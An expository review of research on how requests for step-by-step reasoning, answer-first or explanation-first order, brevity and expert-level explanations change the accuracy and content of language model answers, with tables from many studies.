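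In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the same phrase to prompts for four reasoning models, including the newer GPT-5.2. The phrase raised the share of correct answers on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On competition mathematics, three models' scores fell by between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. They conclude that the phrase helps with recall but not with mathematics, because training has already taught these models to reason well about mathematics. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit that conclusion, since its mathematics score showed a statistically significant rise from 90.4% to 91.6%.

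### Tasks that steps make worse

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on where steps help. It combines results from more than 100 papers with its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Steps brought large gains in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. In the paper's 2024 version, direct answers to MMLU questions were almost as accurate as step-by-step ones unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

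In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, also from 2024, Liu and colleagues looked for cases where step-by-step reasoning does harm. They started with tasks that people do worse when they think in words, and found three types on which reasoning in steps also made language models worse. On one type, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3% lower than GPT-4o did without steps. These are different models, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

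*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists tasks of this kind: picking up an unstated grammar from examples, describing faces, and learning rules that have exceptions. The last task shows how written steps might do harm. If nine of ten red cards belong in group A, a model that writes "red cards go in A" is likely to misplace the tenth, even if it could have remembered that card from the examples.

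Newer experiments have also found accuracy losses on professional questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model, on 4,183 questions, using both a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt for each. The model got 750 questions right only when it answered directly and 512 only when it used steps. Its answer therefore changed on at least 30.2% of the questions, although accuracy fell by only 5.7 points with steps. Some of these changes may be noise, but the 750 to 512 split is too uneven for noise to explain them all.

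In one case, MedGemma's steps correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote. Continuing past the right answer gave the model room for a new error, and it chose neostigmine, a drug that would make the poisoning worse.

Asking for steps can also disrupt the format of a reply. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that seven of nine models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice legal test, when the prompt asked for steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points. The paper suggests that those seven models stopped following the multiple-choice format while they reasoned. If so, some of the lost points come from replies with no readable choice, and the models may not have reached different legal conclusions. On another legal task, the model Nemotron gained 43.8 points when asked for steps because its direct replies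 had often been unreadable.

Asking for visible steps may also make a model that already reasons privately less accurate, though the evidence is weak. In *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing game, o4-mini solved 62% of puzzles normally and 48% when it had to explain each guess first. Each condition had only 50 puzzles, so chance could easily produce this seven-puzzle difference. Private reasoning does not always help either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), turning on thinking mode made one Qwen model less accurate at recognising palindromes.

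A model's size can matter as much as the task. On Kurtulush's programming problems, asking for steps lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 74.4% to 45.7% and raised the larger one's from 62.2% to 85.4%.

### Judgements without a correct answer

People also ask chatbots for judgements, such as how likely a side effect is. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into probabilities between 0 and 100. One prompt allowed only a number, while the other asked for a number and a reason of three or four sentences. Each model received each prompt ten times per expression.

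When asked for a reason, most models gave numbers that varied less from run to run, but the models differed more from one another. Models tend to give both "unlikely" and "likely" higher numbers than people do. When models were asked only for a number, this excess was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones. Asking for a reason reduced that gap in 13 of the 19 models.

Some models misread the task only when asked to explain their answers. GPT-5.4 nano usually gave "impossible" a number near zero, but with the explanation prompt it sometimes answered 50, and at least once 90. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 out of 100. It had estimated how common the prompt's wording was, and its stated reason for the low number was that the prompt's nested quotation marks would rarely occur in ordinary text.

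More variation isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave nearly constant numbers for most expressions, but their numbers for "possible" varied much more when they had to explain. People disagree about this word too, with some placing it near zero and others near 50, so a model that always gives the same number may be obscuring a real ambiguity.

Petridis and colleagues describe the explanation as coming before the final answer, but their prompt specifies a "number" field followed by a "reason" field. A model that follows this order writes the number first. If gpt-oss-20b did so, its remark about quotation marks can't have produced the 1 that came before it, though similar hidden reasoning might have.

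## Whether the answer comes before or after the explanation

A model writes from left to right, so nothing it writes after an answer can have influenced that answer. This matters when comparing explanation modes because replies to a request for steps usually end with the answer, while brief replies often begin with it.

In 2024, several chatbots said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that the wrong replies always gave the answer first and the explanation second. Claude got the comparison right when Xie asked only the question, but got it wrong when Xie told it to answer first and explain afterwards.

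### Separating the request from the text

An experimenter can ask the same question in three formats: the answer alone, the answer followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by the answer. In the first two, the model writes nothing before its answer, so *r* in the earlier formula is empty. If the answers in these two formats differ by more than sampling noise, the prompt's request for an explanation must have caused the difference. In the third format, the answer can also depend on the explanation the model has just written. However, the prompt also changes from "choose, then explain" to "explain, then choose", so the explanation may not account for all of any further difference.

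Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, ran an early version of this comparison at temperature zero. They put between 6 and 32 solved examples in the prompt for the models to copy, rather than just requesting an explanation. In one task, the models read invented facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and had to say who hangs out with a student. In another, they answered questions about encyclopedia passages with misleading extra paragraphs. In the third, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the four models.

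| Model and task | Answer only | Answer, then explanation | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, invented facts | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT, passages | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT, sentence pairs | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002, invented facts | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002, passages | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002, sentence pairs | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

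On the invented facts, text-davinci-002 gained about 9 points even when it explained its answer afterwards. An explanation written after the answer can't change it, so the gain came from the explanations added to the solved examples in the prompt. A user who types "explain your answer" provides no such examples, so that request could have a much smaller effect.

### A housing survey in three formats

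Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, tested whether language models could stand in for residents in a survey about affordable housing. Each prompt described a person by political party and housing situation, such as a Republican with a mortgage. The model then answered as that person about a proposed development at two distances from home, an eighth of a mile and two miles. For each distance, it gave its level of support and its vote on four-point scales.

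Three models that don't reason before they reply answered 90 matched sets of prompts in all three formats. Each set has four questions, so there are 360 comparisons with the direct choices for each model and explanation format.

| Model | Format | Same as direct choice | Less supportive | More supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Answer first | 96.4% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Explanation first | 79.4% | 18.3% | 2.2% |
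| Phi-4 | Answer first | 79.4% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4 | Explanation first | 70.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Answer first | 98.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Explanation first | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.0% |

Qwen and Gemma rarely changed their choices when they explained them afterwards. When they explained first, Qwen changed about a fifth of its choices and Gemma more than a third, mostly towards less support for the development. Phi-4 changed 29.7% of its choices, but the changes went in both directions and its average score barely changed.

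Cai and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not repeat each format to measure sampling noise, but the answer-first results limit how large that noise could be. Apart from chance variation in the sample, answers from two different formats disagree at least as often as answers from two runs of the same format, averaged over both formats. Gemma's direct and answer-first choices disagreed only 1.4% of the time, so its direct choices must have varied very little between runs.

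The explanation-first format could be much noisier than the direct format because the model may write a different explanation on each run. Suppose Gemma always gives the same direct answer to a given question, but when it explains first, it picks one particular other option 35.3% of the time on every question. Two explanation-first runs would then disagree about 46% of the time. The direct format has no noise, so the average for the two formats is about 23%. Subtracting that from 35.3% leaves an excess disagreement of about 12%. If Gemma instead always switched on 35.3% of the questions and never on the others, the excess would be the full 35.3%.

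The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. Noise alone would make choices more supportive about as often as less supportive, but all 127 of Gemma's changes were towards less support, as were 66 of Qwen's 74. Phi-4's changes split 55 to 52 between the two directions, so they could be mostly noise.

It is harder to say why Phi-4 changed a fifth of its choices even when it answered first. In the main survey, which had 720 runs per model, its answers did not vary in at least half of the combinations of party, housing situation and question, which suggests it is usually more stable. The request itself may have changed its answers, or earlier explanations may have affected later choices. Each run covered several questions, so if the model explained each choice before making the next, only its first choice came before any explanation.

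The explanations also changed with the order. When they came before the choice, Qwen mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often, Phi-4 34 points and Gemma 14 points. Writing about how close the development is might make a model less supportive of it, but this can't be the whole reason, because Gemma's support fell the most even though its mentions of distance rose the least.

### Neither order is always more accurate

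Xie also compared the two orders on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models from 2024. Agreement between the orders ranged from 65.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, to 90.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set about jokes made from film titles and musicians' names. Average accuracy was often similar in both orders even though individual answers differed. On LogiQA, Claude scored 72.5% when it answered first and 72.4% when it explained first, but 13% of its answers differed. Some of these differences may be random variation, since Xie reports no repeated runs of the same prompt.

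Two of Claude's replies show how each order can go wrong. In the first, Xie asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude answered before explaining, it chose "no", then said that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986 but that the prize went to him and not to the country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and correctly chose "yes".

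The other question was when to watch out for vampires. When Claude answered immediately, it said that vampires aren't real, which was the correct option. When it reasoned first, it also wrote that vampires are fictional, but then discussed folklore and ended by recommending caution at night.

Tests with images have found larger effects in both directions. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions and changed only whether the explanation or the answer came first. In one task, Qwen-2.5-VL had to match a caption to one of two similar images.

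| Correct image | Accuracy, explanation first | Accuracy, answer first | Agreement between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over both rows, accuracy is almost the same with the explanation first (63.5%) as with the answer first (62.5%). The model seems to have favoured the second image when it answered before explaining. Explaining first reduced this bias but introduced errors elsewhere.

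High agreement does not mean a model is reliable. When the second image was correct, LLaVA-1.5, an older model, gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8% of the time in each order, because it nearly always chose the first image.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses among statements about an image. Putting the answer first changed 39 of 500 predictions, 29 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Answering first was meant to keep a model's own reasoning about a wrong statement from influencing its choice. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, never reached an answer in 3.2% of its replies when it explained first. Excluding unreadable replies barely reduced the advantage of answering first.

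### Reasons given before and after a decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined how order affects the reasons models give. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two people or groups. Models either reasoned step by step and then decided, or decided and then gave their reasoning. Most models answered each dilemma five times in each order, at a temperature of 1.

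A separate model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, based on an action's results, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, based on duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones to get a score between −1 and 1. They also scored the decisions in dilemmas where the groups differed in size, from 0 if a model always saved the smaller group to 1 if it always saved the larger.

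| Order | Reasons score | Decisions score |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decide, then reason | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mainly deontological, but its average score is slightly consequentialist. The score is below zero, on the deontological side, only for dilemmas about gender and social status. It is clearer that models gave more consequentialist reasons after deciding than before.

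Models that decided before explaining cited good outcomes more often but saved fewer people. This is possible because consequentialist reasons include a person's future contribution to society as well as the number of lives saved. A model could save one doctor instead of five criminals and justify this by what the doctor might do later. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide immediately rely on associations from their training data and then construct a justification. Their experiment does not test this directly.

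The researchers also checked whether models that gave a certain reason more often also chose to save the larger group more often. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons written before the decision. But they compare whole models, so they can't show that a particular reason caused a particular choice.

When the prompt asked for a decision followed by a "scratchpad", the models still overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first. Samway and colleagues had to rename it "reasoning" in the decision-first prompt, so the two prompts differ by a word as well as in their order. Researchers running this kind of experiment need to check where the answer appears in the reply.

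Ye and Durrett had found earlier that explanations written after an answer tend to support it, even when the answer is wrong. On the invented facts, InstructGPT's explanation supported its answer 95.2% of the time when the answer came first and 64.8% when the explanation came first. But 51.6% of the explanations written after the answer matched the facts in the prompt, compared with 72.8% of those written before it. For example, the model might answer "James", who hangs out with a plumber called Thomas, and then justify the answer by writing that Thomas is a student. The published figures imply that about 92% of the explanations that followed a wrong answer misstated the facts.

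### Prompts that ask for the conclusion first

A chatbot's hidden instructions can also affect whether it answers or explains first, without the user knowing. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be at the car wash.

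Jo first told Claude, in a ten-line prompt, to work through the situation, task, action and result. Claude recommended driving in all 20 runs, and again in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. Jo then put the same four steps into an interview-coaching app's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and included instructions to "lead with specifics" and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Claude recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

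Jo attributes the failures to the app's prompt, which made the model give its conclusion before working through the steps. One reply from a separate test fits this explanation. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A grader who recorded the final recommendation would have marked the reply correct, even though a user who read only the first line would have got the wrong advice.

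The main results fit this explanation less well. With the profile that scored 0 out of 20, none of the replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after the answer. The long prompt may have prevented the useful reasoning, perhaps because of its word limit or because it told the model to act as a job candidate. Or, once the model had recommended walking, it may have left out the fact that counted against it. The two profiles also produced different results with the same instructions about order, so something else in the prompt must have mattered. Testing the ten-line prompt with only "answer first" added would help separate these causes, as would trying more than one question.

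### When the model has already reasoned

The three-format comparison works only if the model writes nothing before an answer-first reply. Hidden reasoning breaks this condition because it lets the model reach its answer before the visible reply begins.

This makes both possible results harder to interpret. If the answers agree in all three formats, the model may have reached the same answer in its hidden reasoning each time. If the answer-only and answer-first replies differ, the request may have changed the hidden reasoning, so the prompt alone may not explain the difference. Jo avoided this problem because setting the temperature switched off Claude's hidden reasoning.

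Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared models trained to reason with conversational models on choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. They asked 20 models for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence justification, or a choice with a brief mathematical justification, and ran each prompt ten times. The type of request affected all the models to some extent, but the models trained to reason changed their choices much less than the conversational ones.

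Hidden reasoning may be why, since it lets a model work out the better gamble before giving any of the three replies. But the reasoning models also varied less from run to run. Ge and colleagues calculated how often a model chose a given gamble under each of the three prompts, and measured the effect of the request as the gap between the highest and lowest rates. With ten runs per prompt, chance alone produces larger gaps for a model whose choices vary more, so part of the difference between the reasoning models and the others may be noise.

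An experimenter can still ask models that always reason first for all three formats, but can't guarantee that the answer-first reply really starts with the answer.

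## Requests for brief or long answers

A request for a brief answer can make a chatbot more accurate or less accurate, depending on what the model leaves out.

A brief answer may leave out reasoning. In the earlier problem about bags of pens, a model that replies in one sentence may have to produce 41 without first writing 408 and 369, unless it works them out in hidden reasoning.

A brief answer may leave out a qualification or a correction. Suppose a user asks which country will send elite troops to guard French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, wins an election. No country has such a plan. A chatbot can explain this in a longer reply, but if it answers only "Italy", it passes on a falsehood.

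A brief answer may also avoid mistakes that a longer one would make. If each written step has a 2% chance of adding an error that the model never corrects, a five-step answer has about a 90% chance of containing no such errors, and a twenty-step answer about a 67% chance. In the poisoning case described earlier, MedGemma named the right antidote, but kept writing and then chose a harmful drug.

A brief answer is less accurate when it leaves out reasoning or a correction and more accurate when it leaves out mistakes, so these effects can cancel out in an average over many questions. A request for a long answer should have the opposite effects, but it changes little if the model would have written a long reply anyway.

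### Questions with a false premise

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on misinformation in English, French and Spanish. It based its questions, including the one about French institutions, on satirical websites and on forums with joking or misleading posts.

Each model answered 430 prompts that had a neutral instruction or none, and 446 that asked for brevity in one of four wordings, such as "in a few words" or "briefly". Most of these instructions were in the system prompt, which a developer writes and users normally don't see.

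Three language models voted on whether each reply passed. If a question's premise was false, a reply passed if it rejected the premise, treated the question as a joke or said the model knew of no such event. If the question was reasonable and only the satirical answer was false, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. The score therefore measures how well a model avoids particular falsehoods, not accuracy.

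Asking for brief answers lowered the score by up to 20%. The drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models after a correction for the number of models tested.

| Developer | Significantly worse when brief | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
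| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | DeepSeek V3 (original) |
| xAI | Grok 2 | |
| Alibaba | | Qwen 2.5 Max |

With about 440 prompts in each group, the test could easily miss a five-point drop, so the models in the last column may still be affected.

A reposted press report, *That is all*, gives a drop from 84% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74% to 63% for GPT-4o. These numbers are second-hand, and the drop for GPT-4o looks too large for the significance level that Le Jeune and colleagues report, so the figures may come from a different version of the data. The published results compare averages for the two groups of prompts, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped.

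Graders that favour long replies could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 brief and 50 neutral replies by hand and found three grading errors in each group. Grader bias therefore probably doesn't explain the largest drops. But with only 50 replies in each group, the true error rates could still differ by about nine percentage points, so the check can't rule out bias as a cause of the smaller drops.

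Matteo Dora of Giskard, the company that runs the benchmark, offers an explanation in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025). Dora argues that a good rebuttal usually needs more words than a false answer, so a model told to be brief must either invent something short or seem unhelpful.

Lack of space can't be the whole reason, because some corrections are very short. For example, the graders' instructions include a question about the name of the first canine president of the United States, and "There wasn't one" is as short as "Harry the Labrador". Being told to answer in a few words may also make the model more likely to treat the question as if it has an answer. Or the model may fail to detect the false premise because it writes so little before answering.

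An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the model reason at length before asking for a reply of a few words. If the model then corrected false premises as often as it does in long replies, a lack of reasoning would be the likely cause of the errors in ordinary short replies. If it still gave answers like "Italy", the cause would be the short format.

All 17 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and none was a reasoning model. According to Combessie (2025) in *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)*, Giskard added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to a second version of the benchmark. Giskard (2025) reports that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier, although Combessie notes that more capable models do better on misinformation. Neither finding comes from comparing brief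 instructions with neutral ones, so it remains unclear whether asking for brevity still does as much harm.

### When shorter answers score higher

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports the opposite effect. Hakim tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Hakim suspected that the large models were writing too much and making mistakes along the way.

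To test this, Hakim gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer". The brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation, and the answer-only prompt asked for just the letter. For mathematics, the brief prompt set a 50-word limit. The small models' accuracy in the last two rows below is calculated from the gaps Hakim reports.

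| Prompt | Small models' accuracy | Large models' accuracy | Large models' median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five benchmarks.

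| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

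Hakim concludes that wordiness causes the errors and that standard prompts hide what large models can do. The experiment doesn't establish this, partly because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly with the control prompt. Any change of wording could alter some answers, and a model that starts with 40% right has more wrong answers to fix than right ones to lose. A fourth prompt that reworded the control without mentioning length would show how much of the gain comes from rewording alone.

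Hakim also didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems means about 30 more correct answers. If the brief prompt lowered the same models' accuracy by 2.2 points on the remaining problems, they would lose as many correct answers as they gained.

Another difficulty is that the prompts differ in more than length. The control prompt for multiple-choice questions never asks for a letter, but the scoring program looks for one and counts a reply without a readable choice as wrong. A large model could get no credit for describing the right option in words, then full credit when the brief prompt made it write "C". The three multiple-choice benchmarks supply 68 of the 115 problems, and the small models' lead shrank most on those benchmarks.

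Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen replies and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But unreadable replies from large models would have made a problem more likely to be on the list of 115, so such replies could be much more common among those problems than in a random sample.

The BoolQ result fits this explanation. Its control prompt already told the models to answer only yes or no, and the small models' lead did not shrink. Hakim suggests instead that questions about a passage need some elaboration. However, the "brief" BoolQ prompt asked for yes or no "and why", in up to ten words. That is more text than the control prompt asked for, so the comparison doesn't test brevity.

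GSM8K is better evidence for Hakim's claim, because neither prompt fixes the format of the answer. But only 13 of its problems are on the list, so a lead of 7.7 points is a difference of one problem. The scoring program could also have favoured short solutions, because one of its rules takes a number that follows an equals sign, and a long solution usually contains several such numbers.

The brief multiple-choice prompt probably also changed the order of the reply, since it asks for a letter and then a sentence. If the models followed that order, the gain would come from answering before explaining or from the clearer format, not from the shorter explanation.

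The idea that errors build up over many steps also fits the data poorly. On these problems, the large models wrote longer replies than the small ones (202 tokens against 127 on average) but slightly fewer reasoning steps (9.1 against 10.5). Hakim interprets this as elaboration without explicit steps.

The choice of models may also exaggerate the effect. Hakim picked the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and describes the reduction in the small models' lead as an upper bound. Two of the four have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the 70 billion that Hakim otherwise uses to define a large model.

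These results don't contradict the misinformation test. Llama 3.1 405B was tested in both. Brief instructions made it significantly worse at resisting misinformation, but its accuracy on Hakim's problems rose from 41.5% to 67.2% with the brief prompt. The benchmark questions have a correct option or number that fits in a short reply, whereas many of the misinformation questions require the model to reject the question's premise. Brevity could easily hurt performance on the misinformation questions and improve it on the benchmarks, even if much of Hakim's gain turns out to come from the format.

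To test brevity by itself, an experimenter could ask for the answer letter on the first line in every condition and vary only the requested length of the explanation. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it, so a second version should put the letter last. Both versions would need to cover all 1,485 problems, not just the ones that large models had failed.

### When models ignore the request

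A request for a brief answer can only show the effect of brevity if the model follows it. When Hakim's large models were asked for only the answer, they wrote a median of 57 tokens, although a single letter takes one or two. Most of those replies therefore contained more than the answer.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still write out reasoning when told not to. They turned the thinking setting off, or to its minimum for Gemini, and compared replies with and without the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Another model judged whether any text outside the answer contained a step of reasoning. On a sample of 600 replies, its judgements matched those of five human reviewers 98.8% of the time on average.

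In one example, Qwen3-32B had to find the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. When given four options, the model followed the instruction and replied with only a letter. It also followed the instruction when asked whether the area was 50. But when it had to produce the number itself, it did not follow the instruction and worked out that the width was 5 and the length 10 before answering 50.

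The same pattern appears across the six benchmarks. The table also includes a stricter condition, in which the researchers started the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and the model had to continue from there. The reasoning figures cover all the replies, but the accuracy figures cover only the four models that Lei and colleagues tested in all three conditions. The accuracy figures for the instruction condition are calculated from the differences they report.

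| Question type | Visible reasoning, no instruction | Visible reasoning, told to answer directly | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, told to answer directly | Accuracy, forced start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% | 83.85% | 83.93% | 74.66% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% | 77.68% | 72.68% | 59.93% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% | 83.78% | 71.60% | 32.76% |

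Telling the models to leave out their reasoning barely changed accuracy on yes/no questions, but they rarely showed any reasoning on those questions even without being told. On open-ended mathematics, 62% of replies still contained reasoning after this instruction. A researcher who assumed that the instruction had worked would badly underestimate how much leaving out the reasoning matters.

Across the five models whose thinking could be fully turned off, the instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. It removed visible reasoning from about 38% of replies. If those replies account for the whole loss, each one became roughly 40 points less likely to be correct:

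0.15 / 0.377 ≈ 0.40.

This estimate is rough because the instruction may also have shortened the reasoning in other replies, and models may skip the steps more often on easy questions. Still, it is of the same order as the 51-point loss with the forced start. The forced start has its own problems, since some models put calculations inside the answer box and an unusual format may itself cause errors.

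How often a model obeys an instruction to give only the answer depends on the type of question, even when the underlying problem stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The share of replies containing only the answer was 10.5% for the original questions, 62.5% for yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct, and zero when the model had to supply the number. A test of brevity that uses only yes/no questions may therefore find high agreement between brief and long answers because the model can check a proposed answer without writing out its reasoning.

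These figures cover only visible text, not hidden reasoning. Researchers who compare brief and long modes should at least report the length of the replies and how many were as brief or long as requested. Le Jeune and colleagues don't give reply lengths for their two groups, so some of the "brief" replies in the misinformation test may not have been brief.

### Length, uncertainty and confidence

When nobody asks for a particular length, wordiness can be a sign that the model is unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) looked for needless words, such as a repeated question or a list of possible answers, in the replies of 14 models to five sets of questions. GPT-4's replies were wordy about half the time. On all five sets, the models were more uncertain when their replies were wordy. Wordy replies were also less accurate. The largest reported gap was 27.6%, on questions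 about research papers.

Inferring the effect of length from replies written without a length instruction is risky. On Hakim's 115 problems, longer replies from large models were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). The extra words may have caused errors, or harder problems may have led to both longer replies and more errors. In the second case, asking for a one-word answer would not make the problem easier, and the user would lose a clue that it was hard for the model.

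Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident after reading longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

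Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected how confident the model was in each answer. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short reply with an accurate "I'm not sure" may be more useful than several paragraphs of explanation to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to expand on a brief answer and gets the same answer with more text may become more certain of it without any better reason to be.

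## Requests for expert-level or simple explanations

"Explain it at an expert's level", "act as an expert" and "I'm an expert" each give a chatbot different information. If someone asks how to quit smoking and adds "explain it at a doctor's level", the request specifies how technical the reply should be, but the user could be a doctor, a student or a patient who likes detail. "Act as a doctor" gives the chatbot a role without describing the reader, and a doctor talking to a patient would normally use plain words. "I'm a doctor" describes the reader but doesn't specify whether they want technical terms, fewer basics or neither.

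The same differences apply to simple explanations. "Explain it to a child" is a request for easy words, while "act as a child" may lead a chatbot to make a child's mistakes. If the user writes "I'm a child", the chatbot may simplify its answer and also leave out some information as unsuitable.

Only a request for a level is an explanation mode, because giving the model a role or describing the reader doesn't ask for any particular form of explanation. But most experiments that check answers have varied the role or the description of the reader. Few studies have directly tested requests for a level by asking a model the same question at an expert's level and in simple words, then comparing the answers. The closest studies measure how well models adjust their text to a level.

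### Five versions of one report

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave models 98 scientific questions, each with a report an expert wrote in reply. A single prompt asked for five versions of the report, one each for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. In a second experiment, the five readers ranged from a child to an expert.

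They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and had GPT-4.1 identify the separate facts in each version. The share of jargon and the number of facts should both rise at each of the four steps from the simplest version to the most complex. The table shows the percentage of questions for which they rose at all four steps.

| Model | Jargon, student to senior researcher | Facts, student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Facts, child to expert |
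|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1% | 31.6% | 18.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7% | 42.9% | 60.2% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | 45.9% | 32.7% | 79.6% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 24.5% | 46.9% | 36.7% |

If the five versions came in random order, a measure would rise at all four steps for only about 1 question in 120. Panigrahi and August call GPT-5.1's 51.0% close to chance, but 50% is the chance of a rise at a single step. The models therefore distinguished between levels, though not reliably.

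The models adjusted their use of jargon most reliably at the lower end of the academic scale. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student on 94.9% of questions, but it used more for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher on only 27.6%. The lower figure may not matter much, since senior and postdoctoral researchers could often use the same text.

The replies changed in content as well as vocabulary. Each step up the academic scale added facts in 57% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the step, and the simpler version was usually shorter. In one exception, a Claude reply had less jargon and fewer facts at a higher level, but was longer because it explained in plain language what "meta-reason" meant.

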